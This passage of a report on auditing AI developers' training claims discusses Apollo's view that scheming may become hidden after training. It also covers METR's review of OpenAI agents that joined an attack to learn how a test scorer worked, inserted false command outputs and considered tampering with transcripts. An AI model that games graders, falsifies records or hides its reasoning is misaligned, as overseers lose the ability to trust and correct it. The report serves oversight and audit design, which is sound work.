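Further training could then remove the evidence. Each time the developer catches and penalises bad behaviour, the model learns more about what the developer can detect. Penalties on length encourage it to stop writing out reasoning it no longer needs. Training the model to sound helpful and harmless may make its reasoning sound innocuous too, even if no grader reads it. Developers may also clean up any alarming reasoning that remains. Apollo thinks there is a more than about 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards.

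The evidence for this sequence is thin. Apollo observes that in its evaluations of covert behaviour, GPT-5.6 mentions the possibility of a test less often than GPT-5.5 did, plausibly because GPT-5.6 recognises tests so easily that it no longer needs to reason about them. But GPT-5.6 might instead suspect tests less often, and a comparison of two released models doesn't show what happened during either one's training. Apollo also cites models from OpenAI and Anthropic that reason openly about their graders, which they seem to do more as training goes on. This supports the idea that such reasoning is visible when it arises, but so far it has become more visible with training, the opposite of what Apollo predicts in the second half of its argument.

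Apollo itself discusses most of the objections to the proposal. One is that only the released model can harm its users, so its history shouldn't matter. Apollo accepts this for behaviour that is easy to test. If an early checkpoint used slurs, evaluators could check whether the final model does. The objection is weaker when a trait is hard to find in the final model but easy to find during training. For example, a secret instruction to favour one company might be plainly visible in a fine-tuning dataset but affect the model's answers only under rare conditions.

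Apollo has the impression that developers' employees believe nearly all the failures they see have local causes, such as a bad dataset or a broken reward model. If they are right, ordinary debugging may be enough. Apollo worries that staff under pressure to ship a model have an incentive to reach that conclusion, and argues that outsiders should check it. Inspecting the data could provide evidence either way by showing whether a failure came from one faulty environment or from many that seemed sound.

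Other problems are harder to solve. Nobody has found a real model that schemes, so evaluators have no confirmed case on which to test their methods. There is also no agreed limit on how often a developer may clean up a model's reasoning before this amounts to training against the chain of thought. Finally, outsiders would see valuable secrets. Apollo thinks developers can protect bulk data by keeping it on their own machines, but an evaluator can remember an algorithm that takes two sentences to explain. Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection for that kind of secret.

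OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo training checkpoints and records of training interventions for a pilot, according to terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face incident

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the most detailed outside examination of a developer's logs so far, a review of transcripts from OpenAI agents. They were investigating an incident, not auditing a training claim. The transcripts came from a test of hacking skills, and the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. The review is still useful here because an evaluator reading millions of training episodes would face many of the same difficulties.

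OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July 2026, although nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, on 30–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. They could interview OpenAI researchers and request data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Their seven questions included which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

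#### How they obtained the transcripts

On the first visit, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI later added about 200. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as certain keywords. A search like this tends to miss activity that nobody thought to look for.

The researchers checked the set of transcripts against a separate record, the message board that the agents had used. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of these to an agent. METR reports that OpenAI later found six of the 15 in the same transcripts, so some of the apparent gaps came from search errors. But OpenAI's own larger check traced only about a quarter of some 300 messages, which confirmed that most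 of the relevant activity was missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by a much simpler rule. It supplied those from two models that took the test between 7 and 13 July if they contained the message board's address. This added 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. All of them included the agents' original reasoning. When the researchers repeated their check with 100 new messages, they found the exact action that wrote each message in 93 cases and identified a likely author in six more.

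METR concluded that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly more than the sample can establish by itself, since one miss in 100 gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 95.3%. The transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity, because some ended early and others lost material when an agent's computing environment reset. The check also can't detect agents that communicated only outside the board. METR found some communication outside it, but its scans suggested that this was a small minority.

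An evaluator could use the same method on training records. The evaluator could draw 100 entries at random from an independent trace, such as a grader's call log, and look for the matching stored episodes. This would show roughly how much the developer had left out, without requiring a complete set of episodes.

#### How they read them

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, far more than three people could read. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them. The whole investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

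The researchers ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another instance of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The researchers read selected passages themselves. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches.

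The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events. They found places where an agent had seen the current time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere were probably larger. The estimates were also within a few minutes of 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

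#### What they concluded about motives

METR concluded that the agents seemed to join the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. To investigate their motives, the researchers had the model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could give each agent more than one motive:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
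|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents showed interest in both the scorer and solutions, so these figures do little to separate the two. The conclusion depends more on the model's judgement of each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR says these motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully. There is more direct evidence that the agents knew they were acting out of bounds, because several wrote that they were, but the searches on that question covered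 only 10 to 30 transcripts.

All of this assumes that the agents' reasoning reflected their motives. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. But the assumption would be weaker if graders had penalised certain reasoning during training, and the investigation did not cover training. Auditing the claim that OpenAI didn't train against these models' chains of thought would therefore have helped readers judge the findings about motives.

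#### What they could not check

The main model in the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the researchers couldn't query it. They could read what its agents had written, but they couldn't change the instructions to see whether the agents would behave differently. A training audit would have the same weakness if the developer supplied episodes but no checkpoints.

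The investigation also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not explain why a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but they relied on OpenAI's statement that they hadn't been. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

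### Errors by models that read transcripts

METR's account of its model readers describes errors that would matter just as much in a training audit. One model instance overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took a while to notice some of these mistakes. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

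Some errors arose because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. In a training audit, a model might similarly accept an agent's own explanation for exploiting a faulty test, and the evaluator would then count the episode as honest work.

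Results can also depend heavily on the search criteria. METR's search found that at least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. An evaluator should therefore publish the criteria with the result and have people classify a random sample.

That sample can also help correct the number. If a search flags a share *q* of transcripts, correctly flags a share *s* of the true cases, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the estimated true share is:

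*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

METR's search found that agents had inserted false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. The search missed at least one known case, and METR expected the true share to be somewhat higher. METR didn't measure how many cases the search missed or how many it flagged wrongly. If the search caught 80% of cases and flagged none wrongly, the true share would be about 9.2%.

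Another concern is that GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying about the transcripts, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having an unrelated model read a sample of the same material. If the developer won't let the transcripts leave its premises, the evaluator could run an open-weight model on the developer's machines.

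### Records that nobody kept

Part of the log may have been lost or never recorded. Developers often have good reasons to save only a sample of episodes, but this makes rare events hard to find. In Redwood's hypothetical case, 15 episodes in a million are penalised, so a run of 10 million would contain 150 penalised episodes. If the developer had saved one episode in a thousand at random, there would be only a 14% chance that the sample included any of the 150.

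The metrics wouldn't help much, because if the grader deducted one point from each of those 150 episodes, the average reward over the whole run would fall by only 0.000015. A developer could reduce the problem by saving a random sample of episodes, plus every episode that receives an unusually low score or triggers an alert. The evaluator would then need to know how episodes were selected, to avoid mistaking the saved episodes for a representative sample.

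When records are missing, the evaluator should find out when they disappeared and whether the deletion followed a normal schedule. A policy that removes all episodes after 90 days is less suspicious than a three-day gap around a restart. The evidence is lost in either case, though the evaluator may be able to generate new episodes from a surviving checkpoint. These will show only what that checkpoint tends to do, not what the model did during the run or how graders scored it.

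### Summary statistics and OpenAI's perplexity data

Developers are often more willing to share a summary number than the records behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. For a test set of *N* tokens, the measure is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each correct token after reading the preceding tokens. Better predictions give a lower score. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of the training data.

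The data could support a claim about the pace of progress in pretraining, but they give almost no evidence about how reinforcement learning affected a model. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity even though it greatly improves what models can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. That is also the stage when graders might have read the chain of thought.

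Even as a measure of pretraining, log-perplexity per token is not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, because they may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second model looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives 0.225 for both. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

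An evaluator with the right access could check the figures fairly easily by running the original checkpoints on the test set and repeating the calculation. Microsoft has already scored one of its models, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. That shows OpenAI can share the test with another organisation, but it doesn't verify OpenAI's own scores. The evaluator would also need to search the training data for copies of the test code, because a model trained on that code would get a misleadingly good score.

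OpenAI's data don't cover the chain of thought, but an evaluator could calculate a similar number for it by measuring how well an earlier checkpoint predicts reasoning written by a later one. A sudden rise in log-perplexity would show that the reasoning had changed, and roughly when. The evaluator would still have to read the episodes to find out whether the model had started leaving things out.

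## Interviewing staff

An experiment log may show that an engineer stopped a run and changed a grader without showing why, and that engineer may be the only person who knows. Auditors can ask the engineer in an interview. Interviews alone can't establish that a training claim is true, so they are most useful for finding out which records to open and what those records mean.

### What staff know that the documents leave out

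Staff often know where the records really are. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a registry that is meant to cover every training run. An engineer mentions that for a few weeks in March their team launched jobs with an older script that didn't write to the registry. The colleague who prepared the registry had never heard of the script. The evaluator can now search the cluster's job records for runs launched with it.

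Staff also remember exceptions. An engineer launching a run on a Sunday may have skipped the usual review because nobody was available, or a team may have let a grader see the model's reasoning for a day while debugging it. The only trace might be a chat message. Interviewers are more likely to hear about such cases if they ask "When did you last have to work around this check?" than if they ask "Do you follow the procedure?", which invites a yes.

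Written policies tend to be short, so engineers have to interpret them. A rule against training on the chain of thought may not mention length penalties, filters on fine-tuning data, or graders that read a summary of the reasoning. The evaluator can describe these cases to several engineers and ask whether the rule forbids each one. If their answers differ, teams may have applied the policy differently while each believed they were following it.

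### Designing the interviews

The evaluator should interview the people who wrote the graders, launched the runs, chose the fine-tuning data and restarted failed jobs. Managers can explain the policy, but they may describe the process as they designed it rather than as it ran. Commits, job records and tickets carry names, so the evaluator can choose interviewees from them instead of depending on the developer's suggestions.

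Separate interviews work better than a group meeting, where junior staff may defer to whoever speaks first. They may also defer to a manager or company lawyer in the room. The evaluator should ask each person the same core questions in the same words, so that differences between answers reflect what people know and not how they were asked. Follow-up questions can vary.

Interviewees should not have seen the company's own answers. When five engineers agree that no grader received the reasoning, their agreement is better evidence if they haven't read a memo saying so, since otherwise it may add no evidence beyond the memo.

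It helps to start with an open request, such as "Tell me what happened the last time you added a grader." The evaluator can then ask how the person knows each important fact, because "I read the grader's input", "my manager told me" and "I assume so" are very different grounds for the same statement. Seeing a configuration or message can refresh the interviewee's memory, but the evaluator should show it after the open question, because people tend to fit their account to the document in front of them. Asking about something the evaluator already knows from the log gives some idea of how well the person remembers the period.

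Suppose the evaluator asks three engineers which graders could see the chain of thought. Two say none, and the third recalls one in an office-tasks environment. Two against one settles nothing, because the first two may never have worked on that environment. The evaluator should look up its resolved configuration and the inputs its grader received. Most useful answers lead to a record in this way:

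| What an engineer might say | Where the evaluator could look |
|---|---|
| "We used the old launch script in March." | Cluster jobs from March that match no entry in the run registry |
| "That grader saw the reasoning while we were debugging." | Configurations and stored grader inputs from those dates |
| "We took out some strange examples." | The selection code, and the dataset before and after the change |
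| "Someone approved it in chat." | The original message and its date |

If the record no longer exists, the evaluator can report the statement as one person's recollection, with the reason for the missing record.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

METR tried several of these methods in 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic defined this as the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an appendix on how the two organisations worked together.

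The review formally began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report, including the passages it planned to redact. The team could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and let METR ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

Near the start of its assessment, METR sent Anthropic what it called an assurance checklist, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. The checklist contained assumptions that METR expected the assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Several of the assumptions were claims about training, and the table pairs some of these with records an auditor could use to test Anthropic's answers. METR itself worked mainly from internal documents,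 written replies and conversations.

| Assumption on METR's checklist | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought came from pretraining and reinforcement learning on outcomes, and nobody summarised or altered it | Configurations for each training stage, and the software that displays the reasoning |
| Nobody directly optimised the chain of thought to be legible, understandable or approved by humans | Reward terms, grader inputs and fine-tuning filters |
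| The model received no negative reward on its chain of thought for reasoning about scheming, deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour | Stored episodes with their rewards |
| No checkpoint had been seen to sandbag (perform badly on purpose), and monitors that should have caught this were running | Monitoring records, and tests of earlier checkpoints |
| No training aimed to silently reduce a capability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds for autonomy or AI research | Fine-tuning datasets and environments |

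One catch-all item on the checklist was that Anthropic had told METR everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities. Such an item makes it harder for a developer to leave out something important and later excuse the omission by saying that nobody asked.

METR also asked Anthropic to share the completed checklist with its employees. This gives staff a chance to object to wrong answers, but anyone who reads the checklist can no longer serve as an independent check on it. An evaluator can get both benefits by interviewing staff before the checklist is shared.

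After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately and arrange one-to-one interviews. It had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published its review on 28 October, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between Anthropic's answers and what that employee believed.

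### The answer that changed

METR also asked Anthropic for more detail on the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early snapshots of the model, the growth in compute between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and whistleblowing. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls.

Anthropic had indicated in its checklist answers that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked how much pressure there was, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report. Anthropic said in the published version that internal miscommunications on this point had become clear only when METR asked.

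The correction affected METR's judgement. One of Anthropic's main arguments was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might learn not to write down misaligned goals, especially if training had put pressure on it to hide such reasoning. It cited Anthropic's checklist answers as evidence that this had happened to a limited extent. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

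The wording of the second question may have helped. A company can rely on general knowledge of its policy to confirm that pressure was negligible, but someone has to check the records to say how much there was. Wherever staff could easily just confirm a claim, an evaluator can include checklist questions about the quantity, how staff measured it, and who measured it.

A follow-up question to Anthropic exposed this error, and METR doesn't say whether it compared its interviewee's beliefs with the company's original answer or the corrected one. If it used the original, the employee had probably shared the company's mistake, and an interview can't catch an error that everybody believes.

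The process also depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate itself and report an unwelcome result. A developer that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated that it was negligible. To show otherwise, METR would have needed grader inputs, training code, or an employee who knew about the pressure and was willing to say so.

Anthropic's estimates of compute growth had a similar weakness, because METR couldn't directly verify them. Anthropic used the estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. They measured effective compute, which is how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. At first Anthropic shared only a little about its method, but it later explained how it had estimated the contribution of better algorithms. It also told METR whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark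 fitted the trend from early in reinforcement learning. An explanation can show that a calculation makes sense, but checking its inputs would require job records.

### How much protection a few interviews give

A single interview provides little evidence against deliberate concealment. In a hypothetical case, forty people work on a model's training after pretraining. Four of them know that a grader penalised certain kinds of reasoning, and each of the four has a 50% chance of saying so if interviewed. An evaluator who interviews one person at random has a 5% chance of hearing about the grader. If that person doesn't mention such a grader, the evaluator's odds that nobody is concealing anything should rise by a factor of only about 1.05.

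Ten random interviews raise the chance to 42%. If the evaluator instead uses the commit history to find the four people who worked on the grader and interviews them all, the chance is 94%. That figure assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. If a manager has persuaded all four to keep quiet, the chance could be close to zero.

Volunteers aren't a random sample of staff. Someone with a concern might come forward, but someone helping to conceal something probably wouldn't. METR's freedom to contact other employees was therefore valuable, even though METR had little time to use it.

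### Who may speak to evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors' alignment.

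Apollo may talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report in which outside researchers criticise the pilots. One of these researchers, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

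OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. If OpenAI usually grants these requests, the restriction could be fairly mild in practice. But the evaluator still has to know whom to ask for, and the employee who remembers the old launch script may not be named in any of the records the evaluator has seen. Von Arx made a similar point, saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

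Requiring approval in advance is a bigger problem for employees who want to raise a concern. At Anthropic in 2025, staff could volunteer and METR could then contact them privately. Under Apollo's rules, an unapproved employee can't have a substantive conversation with the evaluators without OpenAI knowing.

Without Slack access, interviews are more important but harder to check, because evaluators can't compare an engineer's memory of a restart with messages from the day. The records of training interventions that Apollo is due to receive could fill some of this gap if staff wrote down their reasons at the time.

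### Publishing what an employee said

Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team removed examples with alarming reasoning from a fine-tuning dataset. If Apollo has access to the dataset and the selection code, it can treat the remark as a lead, confirm it in those records, and publish the finding based on them. If the records lie outside the agreed access, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, readers may learn only that there was something OpenAI wouldn't vouch for. The quoted terms don't settle whether Apollo could describe the statement it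 had asked OpenAI to make.

Such a rule is reasonable because engineers misremember things and speculate about other teams' work, and an evaluator could easily publish a casual remark as established fact. An attestation also commits the company, so OpenAI can't blame one employee's faulty memory if the statement later proves false.

But asking for an attestation may reveal the source. If eight approved employees have spoken to the evaluators and only two of them know about the dataset, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned it. An engineer who understands this may decide not to mention the dataset. The evaluators can reduce the risk by asking everyone the same questions and requesting records in broad batches, such as every fine-tuning dataset from one quarter rather than only the one an interviewee mentioned.

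### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees at OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. On 1 October 2026, the company said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The researchers were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

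Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said nobody had told him what he had said wrong, or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

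On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes their fear that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators into the company.

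OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and said that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such organisations.

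Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. It may have acted on a serious leak that had nothing to do with their opinions. Even so, the dismissals could affect later interviews. An engineer at OpenAI knows that a colleague whose job included talking to METR was dismissed, reportedly over how he talked to them, but doesn't know what he did wrong. A cautious engineer would probably say less to an evaluator, even about subjects OpenAI allows them to discuss.

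A published explanation of the violations, without the sensitive details, would have helped staff to understand what was allowed, as would written guidance on what employees may tell evaluators. When OpenAI announced the pilots in November, Korbak argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if evaluators got the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

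### Whistleblower protection and ordinary answers

Whistleblower protection is poorly suited to interviews. It typically covers people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing to particular recipients, such as a regulator or the company's compliance staff. Someone who tells an evaluator that a debugging setting stayed on for two weeks may not be alleging any wrongdoing, and the evaluator, who works under a contract with the developer, may not be one of those recipients. Interviewees therefore can't assume they are protected. Before the interviews begin, the evaluator should find out which laws and company policies would cover them.

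In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and that it had received no sabotage-related reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The reply is useful but narrow, because an engineer who thought the draft understated the pressure on the chain of thought might have seen this as a mistake in a document rather than a breach of the policy, and so would have had nothing to report through that channel.

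The contract between the evaluator and the developer can offer protection that suits interviews better. It could give employees written permission to discuss the subjects under review and forbid the developer from punishing them for honest answers, including answers that stray outside those subjects by mistake. It could also let the evaluator keep interviewees' names confidential and send disputes to someone outside the managers' chain of command. Developers would reasonably want an exception for deliberate leaks of trade secrets. The contract needs to define that exception precisely, because employees who fear a broad reading will be no more candid than they would be without the protection.

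Even a well-written clause against retaliation would be hard to enforce if a developer dismissed an interviewee and gave another reason. The employee would have to show that the interview was the real cause, which is difficult when the developer explains its decision only orally. Requiring the developer to put its reasons in writing and let an independent person examine them would at least give the employee something to contest.

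## Checking that the records are authentic

An evaluator who has read a developer's code and logs and interviewed its staff still needs to know that the records come from training the model being audited. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that an evaluator may need assurance that a developer's information is accurate. They also point out that a developer has an incentive to give evaluators a model version that tests well and customers a different one. A developer could similarly show evaluators the tidy logs of one run and release the weights from another.

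### Gaps, selection and fabrication

Some gaps in the records are accidental, such as when a logging service crashes for six hours and nobody notices. In selective disclosure, everything the evaluator receives is genuine, but the developer has held back the runs or episodes that look bad. In fabrication, someone writes or alters a record so that it describes something that didn't happen, perhaps by replacing a grader's prompt in a stored configuration.

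Read-only access to the developer's live systems helps most against selective disclosure, because an evaluator who can search the experiment tracker may find runs that nobody mentioned or included in an exported file. Live access also makes unintentional gaps easier to spot, such as a stretch of missing step numbers. It helps much less against fabrication, because an administrator could have edited the database before the evaluator logged in.

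Hashes recorded during training can expose later edits. The training software computes a hash of each configuration, grader prompt and batch of stored episodes, and sends the hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the files, to someone outside the company. An evaluator can later hash the files again and compare the results with the outside copy. The outside copy is essential because anyone who can edit a file on the developer's servers can probably replace a hash stored beside it.

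An append-only log protects the sequence of entries as well as their contents. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone deletes or edits entry 500, every later hash changes, and an outsider who holds the hash of entry 600 can detect the change. The developer could still drop entries added since it last sent out a hash, so it needs to send hashes often.

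An entry that was false when the software wrote it will still match its hash, so the evaluator needs evidence from elsewhere to find it. The evaluator can check compute bills and ask the contractors who sold the developer environments or data for their delivery records. If a contractor delivered 40 environments in March and the developer's records contain 38, someone needs to account for the other two. The evaluator can also repeat part of the training and check whether it produces the weights that the developer saved.

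### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out how to do this. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check training work that a company had outsourced. The method has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
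2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
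5. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches for *k* steps, and compares the resulting weights *W*′ with the developer's next checkpoint *W*. The segment passes if the distance between *W*′ and *W* is no more than a tolerance, δ.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if the low-level schedule changes. A re-run may therefore not match the records exactly, even if they are authentic.

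Jia and colleagues measured how far re-run training diverges from the original on two small image classifiers. They scaled the error so that 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. For the smaller classifier, re-running single steps gave an error of about 0.001, while re-running the whole of training gave about 0.96, even though the data, their order and the starting weights were identical. Verifiers therefore have to re-run training in short segments. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers save anyway, the error stayed below 0.57. Using these checkpoints avoids extra storage but requires a loose tolerance, which makes it easier for a false record to pass.

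The method was designed to stop a cheat who wants to spend less on computing than the original training cost. But a developer hiding something about its own training has already paid for that training and might spend more to cover it up. Researchers later found other weaknesses in the method, several of which arise from a developer's freedom to choose the starting weights or the training examples.

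### Testing whether a dataset produced a model

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a protocol that gives the developer much less freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily adjust the dataset afterwards to fit its checkpoints.

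They also found a cheap way to test each segment without re-running it. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define:

memorization(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.21 to 3.12. The document's memorization score is the loss on unseen text minus the loss on the document, so it rises from −0.01 to 0.08. The verifier would expect this rise if the developer trained on the document between those checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over a sample from each segment.

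Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The tests sampled 1% of the data and detected both invented checkpoints and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the claimed data. The new tests used 1.3% of the original training compute. Re-running suspicious segments takes more compute, and the verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the data, code and weights.

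Undeclared data are much harder to detect because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. When the researchers secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment, the memorization scores looked normal, but the weights had moved unusually far and re-running the segment exposed the mismatch. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method in *Training Witnesses* and confirmed that the test doesn't reliably detect additions. This seriously limits its use for checking claims such as "we did not train on this material", which are false precisely when there is undeclared data.

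### What re-execution can show about reinforcement learning

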